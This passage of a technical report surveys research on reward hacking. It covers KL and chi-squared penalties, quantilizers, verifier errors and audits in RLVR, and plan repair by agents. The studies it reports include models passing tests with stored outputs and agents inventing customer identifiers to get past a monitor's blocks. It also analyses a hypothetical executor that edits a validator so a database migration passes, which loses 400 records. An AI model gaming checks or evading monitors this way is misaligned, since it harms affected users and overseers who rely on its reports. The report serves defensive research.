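- In the diabetes simulator, the true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts the price of insulin first.
- A 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot trains against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model provides the true reward.
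- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which every tomato looks watered.

They trained each combination of penalty and strength with five random seeds. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) at the best strength, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
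|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
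| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Penalizing differences in occupancy instead of actions helped most in the glucose task. Action penalties gave no improvement over the reference policy, while occupancy penalties closed over 80% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the chi-squared occupancy penalty closed only about 11% of the gap. A KL penalty on visited states alone did better in that task, with a true reward of −10.24. In the traffic task, however, a chi-squared penalty on states alone barely helped.

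For the chatbot, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. Chi-squared improved on the reference policy at penalty strengths from 0.0008 to 0.08, whereas KL did so at only two of the strengths tested, 0.025 and 0.08. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained chatbots with the reference policy, it preferred the chi-squared versions 52% to 54% of the time across the five seeds. The range for KL was 12% to 54% because one seed ended in reward hacking. Chi-squared was therefore more reliable, but neither penalty improved the chatbot much.

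These comparisons show every penalty at its best, because the experimenters used the true reward to choose its strength. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this. In the traffic task, the chi-squared occupancy penalty gave a true reward of −1,150 at the best strength but −54,350 at a quarter of that strength, which is almost as bad as using no penalty.

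A stronger penalty wasn't always safe either. In the glucose task, setting λ to the full standard deviation of the proxy gave a result of −113,300, far below the reference policy's. According to the theorem, exact optimization with this λ can't do worse than the reference policy, so the failure probably comes from the approximations used in training.

### Estimating where a policy goes

The designer can calculate a policy's action probabilities directly, but not its occupancy measure, which also depends on how the environment responds. Laidlaw and colleagues collect runs from both policies and train a discriminator, a classifier that predicts which policy produced each state and action. A perfect discriminator would output the logarithm of the ratio μ/μ₀. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and improving the policy with PPO. A penalty proportional to the estimated ratio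 is subtracted from the reward at each step.

Estimating chi-squared divergence requires exponentiating the discriminator's output, so an error of 1 in the logarithm changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty at each step and discard the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimate the divergence. These measures weaken the protection against rare events. The heavy-tail policy with t = 10,000 produces an extreme outcome one time in 1,000, so discarding the top 1% would remove all of these outcomes and give an estimate near zero instead of a million. In the pandemic task, the cap was 0.1, so a state would still be worth visiting if it offered enough extra proxy reward to outweigh that penalty. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the results, but without a cap, numerical errors stopped the training.

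Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original method still visited states and actions the reference policy never visited, where the penalty should be infinite. They attributed this to training the discriminator too little in each round. Training it more reduced these visits and improved the policies' worst-case reward. Their own method, which maximizes the exact worst-case reward, achieved a higher one still.

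They also prove that the error in the estimated ratio shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. The result concerns the average error over the reference policy's visits, so it barely constrains the error in states that policy rarely reaches. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no unvisited states. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have missed rare events, which they regard as an open problem.

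### When no penalty strength works

Even with exact occupancy measures, a penalty can fail to separate reward hacking from improvements the designer wants. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests this in four grid worlds. In each, it compares a safe reference policy, a hacking policy trained on the proxy reward, and a desired policy trained on the true reward. It then checks whether any penalty weight λ gives the desired policy the highest penalized proxy reward of the three.

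Suppose the reference policy has a proxy reward of 5, the desired policy has a proxy reward of 10 and is at distance 4 from the reference policy, and the hacking policy has a proxy reward of 50 and is at distance 5. The desired policy beats the reference policy only if λ is below 1.25 and beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 40, so no λ makes it beat both. If the hacking policy has a higher proxy reward than the desired policy and is also closer to the reference policy, it beats the desired policy for every positive λ.

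The table shows the percentage of ten seeds for which a suitable λ existed. The policies either chose actions with probabilities that rose smoothly with their estimated values, or chose a random action 5% of the time and the best action otherwise.

| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, root of chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
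| Smooth, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% random, root of chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 5% random, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Opryshko and colleagues ranked three fixed policies rather than training new ones with the penalty. A trained policy could end up between the reference policy and the desired one, and Theorem 5.1 guarantees only that it will be no worse than the reference policy. The distance to the desired policy also depends on the reference policy. In their tomato task, Laidlaw and colleagues built the reference policy by training on the true reward and then adding 10% random actions, so it was close to a much better policy. The chi-squared penalty worked well there, even though Opryshko and colleagues seldom found a suitable λ in a similar task. The objection is therefore strongest when the reference policy is safe but far from good.

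In their alternative, the agent simulates further training with and without each surprising new experience, then scores both resulting policies using what it has learned about reward so far. It discards the experience if including it would lower the score. The method doesn't limit distance from a reference policy. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents using it earned true rewards comparable to those of agents trained on the true reward. The method needs initial data free of reward hacking, and it fails if the agent has already learned to value the exploit.

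### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which limits the probability ratio without estimating a divergence. It ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as an alternative to an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

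A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. For any cost that can't be negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb E_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{cost}]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\text{cost}].$$

The quantilizer bound requires only a finite average loss. If losses exceed t with probability t⁻¹·⁵ for t ≥ 1, their average is 3 but their variance is infinite, so the chi-squared inequality gives no finite bound. A quantilizer with q = 1% still has an expected loss of at most 3/0.01 = 300.

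In the museum example, the top 10% of the reference policy consists of the complete answer and the invented one. A quantilizer with q = 10% gives the complete answer 99% of the time, and true utility averages 1.98, which is higher than under either penalty. With q = 0.1%, it invents details every time.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization when the designer knows only the average hidden cost of the reference policy. The guarantee assumes that the proxy never underestimates true utility. If people's usual behaviour also has hidden benefits, these can offset hidden harms in the average, and a quantilizer might keep the harms but lose the benefits. Carey proves that the guarantee disappears if such benefits can be arbitrarily large.

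Carey tested quantilizers in three altered video games and control tasks by training neural networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilizers had higher true reward than agents that maximized the proxy in all three tasks. But compared with imitating all the demonstrations, they did substantially better in only one task, with q = 1%, and somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied in theory.

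The limit on the ratio applies to each decision, so an agent that quantilizes at every step can multiply the probability of a sequence of actions by 1/q per step. With q = 10% and 500 steps, the factor could reach 10^500. An executor should therefore quantilize over complete repairs. It could ask a trusted planner for 100 repaired itineraries and choose at random among the ten that score best. If the planner proposes a particular faulty itinerary once in 10,000 attempts, the executor would choose it at most once in 1,000 repairs. If the executor always took the itinerary with the highest score, it could choose the faulty one up to once in 100 repairs.

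## Imperfect verifiers: closeness cannot tell a correct answer from an accepted error

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned reward model with an automatic check, called a verifier. It compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's program against tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Training on this reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A reward of 0 or 1 has no heavy tail, so the policies that Kwa and colleagues constructed, with huge rewards at almost no KL divergence, can't exist here. But verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers, and these accepted errors earn the same reward as correct answers.

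A program can pass every available test and still fail on inputs that the tests omit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites a case in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The trained models often listed the label of each example instead of giving a rule, and the verifier accepted these answers because it checked only the labels.

### The KL penalty in current recipes

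*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO, as the dominant algorithm for RLVR. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight answers pass, the average is 0.375. Before the division, the passing answers have an advantage of 0.625 and the failing ones −0.375, so training makes the passing answers more likely.

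The standard GRPO objective includes a KL penalty towards a reference policy, but developers disagree about whether to keep it. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) keep it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) keeps it too, but periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy because thousands of training steps can take the policy far from its starting point. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, sets the penalty to zero. These examples don't show how common each choice is, though *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) says practical training often uses little or no KL penalty.

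*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual reason for dropping the penalty, that there is no learned reward model to protect. Dropping it also saves the reference model's memory and computation. *Gazal-R1* adds that the policy moves a long way during training with or without the penalty. *Scaling Up RL*, however, credits the penalty with reducing overfitting to spurious reward signals.

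Developers who keep the penalty often make it small. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common β and describes 1 as far above the usual values. At the optimum, training can multiply the odds of an accepted answer by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 72 billion for β = 0.04. A β of 0.04 may steady training, but it hardly limits how far the final policy can move from the reference policy.

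### The mix of accepted answers at the optimum

For a single prompt, let p be the probability that the policy's answer passes and p₀ the same probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]+p\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{pass}}+(1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{fail}}.$$

The bracket measures the change in how often answers pass. KL_pass measures the change in the mix of passing answers, and KL_fail does the same for failing answers.

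The average reward is p, so changing the mix of passing answers adds to the penalty without adding reward. The best policy therefore keeps the reference policy's mix for every β above zero. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives this result from this kind of split. The result also follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, e^(1/β). The share of errors among the accepted answers to a prompt is therefore the same as in the reference policy.

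Suppose a model is asked to write a program that sorts a list, and it has three possible answers. The first is a correct program. The second sorts nothing but passes the known tests because it contains their expected outputs. The third fails the tests.

| | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 6% | 14.3% | 62.0% | 75% |
| Stored test outputs (accepted error) | 2% | 4.8% | 20.7% | 25% |
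| Failing program | 92% | 80.9% | 17.4% | almost 0% |
| *Errors among accepted answers* | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| *KL from reference (nats)* | 0 | 0.06 | 1.64 | 2.53 |

A stronger penalty makes the accepted error and the correct program less common in the same proportion, so no value of β gets the model above 75% correct. Weakening the penalty never lowers true utility here, because correct answers become more common along with the errors. In the museum example, by contrast, the invented answer had the highest reward, and weakening the penalty far enough destroyed nearly all the true utility.

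A hard cap on KL has the same effect if it is below ln(1/p₀), which is 2.53 nats here. With a larger cap, the policy can pass every time without reaching the cap, and neither the reward nor the cap determines how it divides its answers between correct programs and accepted errors.

The result holds for each prompt separately, but a total over many prompts can make it look as if training favored errors over correct answers. Suppose that on an easy prompt 80% of answers are accepted and 5% of the accepted answers are errors, while on a hard prompt 8% are accepted and 25% of those are errors. Errors then make up 6.8% of all accepted answers. If training raises both acceptance rates to 100% without changing the error rate among accepted answers on either prompt, the overall figure rises to 15%, because accepted answers to the hard prompt now make up a much larger share of the total. Li and colleagues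 calculate that this effect alone causes a rise of 5.7 percentage points in their test environment.

### How gradient training changes the mix

Training takes many small steps and may never reach this optimum, particularly with little or no KL penalty. Both 2026 papers on verifier errors show that ordinary gradient ascent can change the mix of accepted answers even in the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable score. If two answers earn the same reward, the more common one gains faster, because the model produces it more often and training therefore reinforces it more.

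In the sorting example, the correct program starts three times as common as the accepted error. Gradient ascent with no penalty would reduce the error's share of accepted answers from 25% to about 1.5% by the time 99% of answers passed. Swapping the two starting probabilities would instead raise that share from 75% to about 98.5%, with the same reward.

A KL penalty opposes this drift but may not stop it in practice. *ARMOR* (2026) trained language models with several penalty strengths β and measured the divergence in both directions. A larger β greatly reduced KL(π‖π₀), the quantity in the penalty. The reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π), fell much more slowly because the policy had stopped using some valid lines of reasoning that the reference policy used. The usual penalty penalizes a policy for writing answers that are unlikely under the reference, but only slightly for abandoning answers that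 the reference gives.

### Errors shared across prompts

A language model answers every prompt with the same parameters, so an update on one prompt also changes its answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this with a small neural network that multiplied two digits from 2 to 9. With only 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, from "00" to "99", they could calculate every answer's probability exactly instead of sampling. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one specific wrong answer.

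The experiment varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer, from each of the 64 prompts having its own to all 64 sharing one. The verifier's error rate stayed at one wrong answer in 99. Before RL, the network had an accuracy of 0.441 and a hack fraction (the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over prompts) of 0.128.

After training without a KL penalty, the average hack fraction was 0.025 and accuracy was 0.974 when each prompt had its own accepted error. When all prompts shared the same accepted error, the average hack fraction was 0.160 and accuracy was 0.840.

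A simplified calculation shows why sharing matters. Suppose a wrong answer has the same probability on every prompt, every prompt has pass rate V, and all prompts influence one another equally. A prompt that accepts the wrong answer pushes its probability up in proportion to 1 − V, which is the answer's advantage there. A prompt that rejects it pushes it down in proportion to V. If a fraction u of prompts accept it, the average push is proportional to

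$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V.$$

If the pass rate is 60%, an error that the verifier accepts on 80% of prompts therefore becomes more common, and one that it accepts on 30% becomes rarer. As training raises the pass rate, the same error can become more common at first and rarer later.

This formula is only a rough guide. Li and colleagues found that it correctly predicted the direction of the effect between prompts for just 53% of the prompts they checked. A version that accounted for how often the model gave the wrong answer on each prompt and how strongly the prompts influenced one another was right for 70%. If the model gives a wrong answer mainly on prompts where the verifier accepts it, the other prompts do little to suppress it.

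Li and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by training a separate copy of the network for each prompt. The results support it, since the hack fraction no longer depended on how many prompts shared the error. When the same error was accepted on every prompt, using separate copies reduced the hack fraction by 0.090 and reached an accuracy of 0.959.

The average of 0.160 is weak evidence that training amplifies shared errors, because the ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median of 0.11 was below the starting level. Other training settings gave a much clearer increase. The table shows the average change in hack fraction. Adam and plain gradient ascent are two ways of turning gradients into parameter updates.

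| Training method | Each prompt has its own error | All prompts share one error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 (main result) | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | +0.21 | +0.87 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −0.10 | +0.66 |
| Plain gradient ascent | −0.08 | +0.87 |

Errors fared better in every row when all prompts shared them, but whether they gained or lost overall depended on the learning rate.

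Li and colleagues also added a KL penalty. With β = 0.3 and a separate error for each prompt, the hack fraction stayed at its starting level, as the theory predicts. But training without the penalty had reduced errors, so adding the penalty lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. About two thirds of this loss comes from keeping the original mix, which limits accuracy to about 0.87 even if every answer passes. The rest comes from answers that still fail. The penalty helps only if the reference policy's mix is better than the one training would otherwise produce, and we cannot tell from the verifier's scores whether it is.

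### Choosing which verifier errors to fix

The same experiments show that removing equal numbers of errors from a verifier can have very different effects. Li and colleagues had the verifier accept two wrong answers for each of 64 prompts, one shared by all the prompts and one unique to each. They then compared a patch that removed the shared error with a patch that removed all the unique ones. Each patch eliminated 64 combinations of a prompt and a wrong answer.

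Accuracy after training was 0.987 with the patch that removed the shared error and 0.909 with the other patch. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew from 8 percentage points to 38 (95% confidence interval 22 to 55). The verifier's score was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer watching only that score would not have noticed the difference.

Independent models for each prompt showed a gap of 6 points, so the influence of prompts on one another explains little of the gap at the lower learning rate. The advice to fix shared errors first therefore depends mainly on the result at the higher rate. The network also has only about 100,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues planted the errors in its earlier training. They haven't tested whether the effect occurs in full-sized language models, where a shared error might be a common shortcut instead of an identical string.

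### Why the verifier's results can't identify the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to detect accepted errors in the training data from only what training with the verifier produces, even with access to every prompt, answer, reward, probability and gradient. They assume that the verifier accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones.

The proof compares two definitions of correctness that are both consistent with everything the verifier reports. In the sorting example, the first is the ordinary definition. The second swaps the two passing programs, so that the one with stored outputs counts as correct and the one that sorts counts as an error. The verifier accepts both programs under either definition, so the rewards, sampled answers, and training updates are the same. A monitor with access only to this record labels each program the same way in both cases,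 so it must be wrong in one of them. An adjustment to training that makes errors rarer under one definition makes correct answers rarer under the other. Collecting more results from the same verifier doesn't help, because they are also the same under both definitions.

A similar comparison shows that we cannot tell from the record whether any accepted answers are wrong. The record would be the same if they were all correct, so an alarm based on it would sound just as often when there were no errors.

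These proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every definition of correctness consistent with the verifier, but they don't show that every monitor fails on every task. Anyone who reads the program with stored outputs can see that it doesn't sort, because they know what sorting means. The rewards don't contain that knowledge. The gradient regularization that Ackermann and colleagues proposed also relies on an additional assumption, that similar responses have similar true rewards. Where this holds, it rules out some of the alternative definitions. In one of Moya and colleagues' small simulated problems, however, accepted errors became more common despite gradient regularization.

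A KL penalty adds no information about which accepted answers are correct. If the reference policy gives a correct answer and an accepted error a probability of 5% each, raising either to 50% at the expense of failing answers produces the same divergence. When good and bad changes pass the same check, their distance from the reference policy can distinguish them only if that policy already gave one a higher probability.

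### When a KL limit keeps errors rare

Closeness limits how much more common accepted errors can become. Moya and colleagues apply the earlier bound for rewards in a fixed range to show that, at a KL divergence of K, the probability of an accepted error can change by at most √(K/2). Accepted errors are therefore guaranteed to stay rare if they were rare in the reference policy and K is small, though they may also stay rare otherwise.

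The limit is hard to use at ordinary settings. If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, K can't exceed (1 − p₀)/β. In the sorting example with β = 0.04, K could therefore be as high as 23 nats, where the limit rules out nothing. To guarantee that the accepted error gains no more than 5 percentage points, K must be at most 0.005 nats, which requires a β of about 184. The penalized optimum would then raise the pass rate only from 8% to 8.04%. The two-outcome calculation from the start of this report gives a tighter limit. At the same K, it allows the error to rise from 2% to about 3.6%, but keeping K that small is still impractical.

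At the exact optimum, the frequency of an accepted error depends more on the reference policy's mix of correct answers and accepted errors than on the size of the limit. If the reference policy gave the correct program 8% of the time and the accepted error once in a million answers, the error would appear only about 12 times in a million even when every answer passed. That is much rarer than the general limit suggests, but it depends on training preserving the mix.

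### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues add the missing information with audits, in which a person or system with access to the truth labels some of the accepted answers as correct or wrong. The obvious way to use these labels is to adjust the parameters to make the known errors less likely, but this can also make correct answers less likely because they depend on the same parameters.

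Their method, projected audit correction, removes the part of the adjustment that would change the overall pass rate. Let g be the gradient of the probability that an answer passes, and h the gradient of the probability of an accepted error. The correction added to the ordinary training update is

$$u=-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right),$$

where λ sets its strength. This direction is perpendicular to g, so a small step along it leaves the pass rate unchanged. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so any probability that the correction takes from errors must go to correct answers.

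Suppose an ordinary update would raise accepted errors by 3 percentage points and correct answers by 1. A correction that shifts 5 points from errors to correct answers would make errors fall by 2 and correct answers rise by 6, and the pass rate would still rise by 4. If the correction shifted only 2 points, errors would still rise by 1. The correction therefore reduces errors only if it is larger than the increase that training on the verifier would otherwise cause, and it has no effect if h points exactly along g.

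The theorem assumes that audits cover all the errors the policy makes. In practice, a developer can audit a random sample of accepted answers and give each error found more weight. If each accepted answer has a 25% chance of being audited, each error found counts four times. The estimate of h is then right on average, but noisier than with a full audit.

Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace six digits using a substitution table, producing a twelve-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced an accepted error. The model had already learned from examples of correct answers, copied hints and failures before it was trained for 20 rounds with no KL penalty. The results table shows averages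 over five runs on test prompts.

| Training | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction, all audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO with projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |

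With GRPO alone, the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correct answers almost disappeared. Before RL, 56% of accepted answers were wrong. If that share had been the same on every prompt, the KL-regularized optimum could have been correct about 44% of the time. A KL penalty might therefore have prevented much of the damage, but most accepted answers would still have been wrong.

Audits did far better, and auditing a quarter of accepted answers took only about 72 labels per run. The benefit of the projection is less clear. After five rounds with full auditing, the projected correction was 85.0% correct on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% without the projection. By the end, however, the unprojected correction was at least as good at every level of auditing.

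The task also suited random audits because errors were common from the start. If only one accepted answer in 10,000 were wrong, 72 audits would have less than a 1% chance of finding an error. The audit labels in these experiments were always right, whereas human reviewers may miss the same faults as the verifier. The work of Li and colleagues suggests prioritizing answers or shortcuts that recur across many prompts, since training is more likely to amplify those.

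An executor that draws repairs from a trusted planner until one passes its checks is in the same position as the KL-regularized optimum. If 2% of the planner's passing repairs are faulty, 2% of the repairs the executor chooses will be faulty. Preferring fewer edits lowers this figure only if faulty repairs tend to involve more edits than sound ones, which someone has to check by examining a sample of passing repairs.

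## An executor repairing an approved plan

An instruction to change as little as possible protects the person who approved a plan only if harmful repairs also count as large ones. Planning research usually measures the size of a change as Fox and colleagues did when they introduced plan stability in 2006. They count the actions that appear in one plan but not the other, and a change is more stable when there are fewer of them. Replacing a hotel counts as two differences, because one booking is removed and another is added. Yuan and colleagues count the same replacement as one edit, but neither count depends on what the actions do.

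*STRIPS*, a robot problem-solving system from 1972, already had a monitor that recognized failures and replanned to return to the original plan, according to *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*. Fox and colleagues argued that stability, or closeness to the original plan, matters because observers and cooperating agents rely on predictable plans. In one of their delivery-planning tests, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, while replanning from scratch changed 66.0%.

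Repairs that stay close to the original plan can also fail more often. Yuan and colleagues tested 200 repairable itineraries in which two or three bookings became unavailable at once. The table compares three methods. Full replanning ignores the old itinerary. Hierarchical repair replaces the part of the plan around the failure, then a larger part if the first attempt doesn't work. Local editing makes a limited number of changes directly. Full replanning and local editing used the same language model.

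| Method | Repaired, one disruption | Repaired, two or three | Average edits, two or three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 96.0% | 93.0% | 9.1 |
| Hierarchical repair | 95.7% | 89.0% | 2.2 |
| Local editing | 83.7% | 67.0% | 2.1 |

With two other language models, local editing trailed full replanning by 10 and 17 percentage points on the harder cases. Yuan and colleagues caution that the methods also differ in the feedback they receive, the replacements they may consider and the compute they may use, so closeness alone may not explain the gaps. Hierarchical repair made about as few edits as local editing but trailed full replanning by only four points. This suggests that an executor can stay close to the approved plan and perform nearly as well as full replanning if it may widen its search when a narrow repair fails.

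### When to repair, replan or abandon

Tewari derives a rule for this choice from the price of changing a plan. Suppose a plan has n remaining actions and one of them fails. Every action that depends on it, directly or through other actions, may need to change too. The effective depth of the damage, d, is the share of the remaining actions affected. The agent can repair the plan, replan from scratch or abandon the goal, which includes handing it to a person. The values of these choices are

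$$U_{\text{repair}}(d)=V-\Delta(d)-c_R(d)-\sigma\,\delta_R(d)\,n,$$

$$U_{\text{replan}}=V-c_P-\sigma\,\delta_P\,n,\qquad U_{\text{abandon}}=W.$$

V is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ(d) is how far the repaired plan falls short of it. c_R and c_P measure the computation needed for the repair and the new plan, and δ_R·n and δ_P·n are the corresponding plan distances. σ is the penalty per unit of distance, which represents the trouble a change causes for people and systems that have relied on the plan.

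As damage deepens, repair becomes harder and its result worse, while the value of a fresh plan stays the same. The agent should therefore repair below a threshold depth of damage and replan above it (Proposition 1). If a fresh plan would be worth less than W, the agent should repair as long as repair is worth more than W, and otherwise abandon the goal. With Tewari's baseline values and a plan of 30 actions, the threshold is 32% when changes carry no penalty. It rises to 65% at σ = 0.25, and when σ is 0.67 or higher, repair beats replanning at every depth.

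The shape of the plan determines how far damage spreads. Proposition 2 gives the expected number of affected actions when one fails at random:

$$1+\frac{R}{n},$$

where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other. If all 30 actions are independent, a failure affects one action. If each depends on the one before, it affects 15.5 on average, and if they form three separate chains of ten, it affects 5.5. A planner can therefore make a plan easier to repair before anything goes wrong, by avoiding unnecessary dependencies.

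Proposition 3 gives the price at which the agent should keep a worse plan:

$$\sigma^*=\frac{\Delta(d)+c_R(d)-c_P}{n\,(\delta_P-\delta_R(d))}.$$

When damage reaches half the plan in the same example, a fresh plan is worth 37 after the deduction for computation, and the repaired one about 34.6. The fresh plan differs from the old one by 24 units and the repaired plan by 3.75, so any penalty above 0.12 per unit of change favours the repaired plan. Without the deduction for computing the fresh plan, the penalty would have to exceed 0.27 per unit. An agent that needs little computation to plan and has no per-unit penalty on changes would replan after almost every disturbance. The fixed re-review penalty wouldn't prevent this, because repair and replanning both incur it.

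When disruptions recur and every revision involves some loss, the best agent tolerates some mismatch between its plan and the world, and keeps a plan it would not choose if it were starting afresh (Proposition 4). Tewari also assumes that repairs leave "patch debt", a continuing loss that grows with each repair. Once that debt is large enough, the agent should rebuild the plan instead of patching it again. Measuring the damage is useful only if the result could change the decision (Proposition 5). Suppose repair is better than replanning by 4 when the damage is shallow and worse by 6 when it is deep, and both are equally likely. A perfect diagnosis is then worth 2.

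Tewari proves these propositions and checks them numerically, finding no violations in 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model. Those checks show that the algebra is right, but they don't test whether the model describes real agents. He ran no experiments with agents and fitted no parameters to data, and his comparison with the results of Fox and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues is qualitative. He discloses that he works for an investment firm that focuses on AI. The model's most important input, Δ(d), is also the hardest to observe. An agent can log its computing use and count its changes, but Tewari notes that it can learn Δ(d) only from occasional audits that run both repair and replanning on the same failure.

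### What language-model agents do after a failure

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) compared agents' plans with the steps that human experts considered essential. The 104 tasks, such as finding the nearest store and setting it as the user's home store, took place on live websites. When a step failed repeatedly, the agent could continue from the last successful step or write a new plan. The table shows how one round of replanning changed the plans of GPT-5 nano, a small language model, as classified by a language-model judge.

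| Human steps | Plain language, before | Plain language, after | Formal notation, before | Formal notation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched exactly | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Missing from the plan | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |

Replanning improved task success but made the plans less similar to the human ones. In the formal notation, the share of missing steps rose more than sixfold. Some of those steps may be ones the agent had already completed, though the plain-language plans show no such rise. The study compares the agent's plans with human plans, not with plans that a person approved, so it can't show how many approved steps an agent would drop. It does show that the success rate can rise even as plans lose steps that people consider essential.

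*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that almost every system that enforces safety rules responds to a violation by blocking the action or aborting the task, rather than repairing the plan. The exception, Agent-C, replaces the forbidden action with a permitted one. This raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. The survey lists replacing a whole segment of a plan, with a check that the new segment obeys the rules, as an open problem.

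Blocking alone did badly in one study of simulated customer-service transactions. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they tried other unsafe routes, such as inventing customer identifiers to get past authentication. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from a single unreplicated study of two open-weight models. The 5% figure also doesn't isolate the effect of blocking, since the models may have struggled with the tasks even without it.

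### A database migration

Suppose a company is moving 2 million customer records to a new database. An engineer has approved five steps: take a snapshot, copy the records, validate the copy, switch traffic to it, and delete the old copy. Validation fails because the parser, the program that converts the records, has garbled 400 of them. The executor can correct the parser and copy the records again, edit the validator to skip the garbled records, or stop and ask the engineer.

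| Response | Steps added | Usable records missing at the end | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the parser, copy again, validate again | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Edit the validator, validate again | 2 | 400 | 0.1% |
| Stop and ask | 0 | Migration unfinished | 79.9% |

If an executor must finish the migration with the fewest added steps, it edits the validator. It then switches traffic and deletes the old copy, as approved, which leaves the snapshot with the only good version of 400 customers' records. The number of added steps doesn't reflect this damage, because the repair barely changes the plan and the damage comes from a later step that the repair leaves unchanged.

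Tewari's model would favour the same repair if the executor judged quality by whether validation passes. The edit requires less computation and a smaller plan distance than a new copy, and its apparent quality gap is zero. His measure of depth doesn't rule out the edit either. Both remaining steps depend on validation, so the measure counts the whole remaining plan as damaged. Tewari notes that this overstates the damage if another action can produce the same effect as the failed one. Correcting the parser can do this. Editing the validator also seems to do so if the plan records the third step's effect as "validation passed" rather than "every record is valid".

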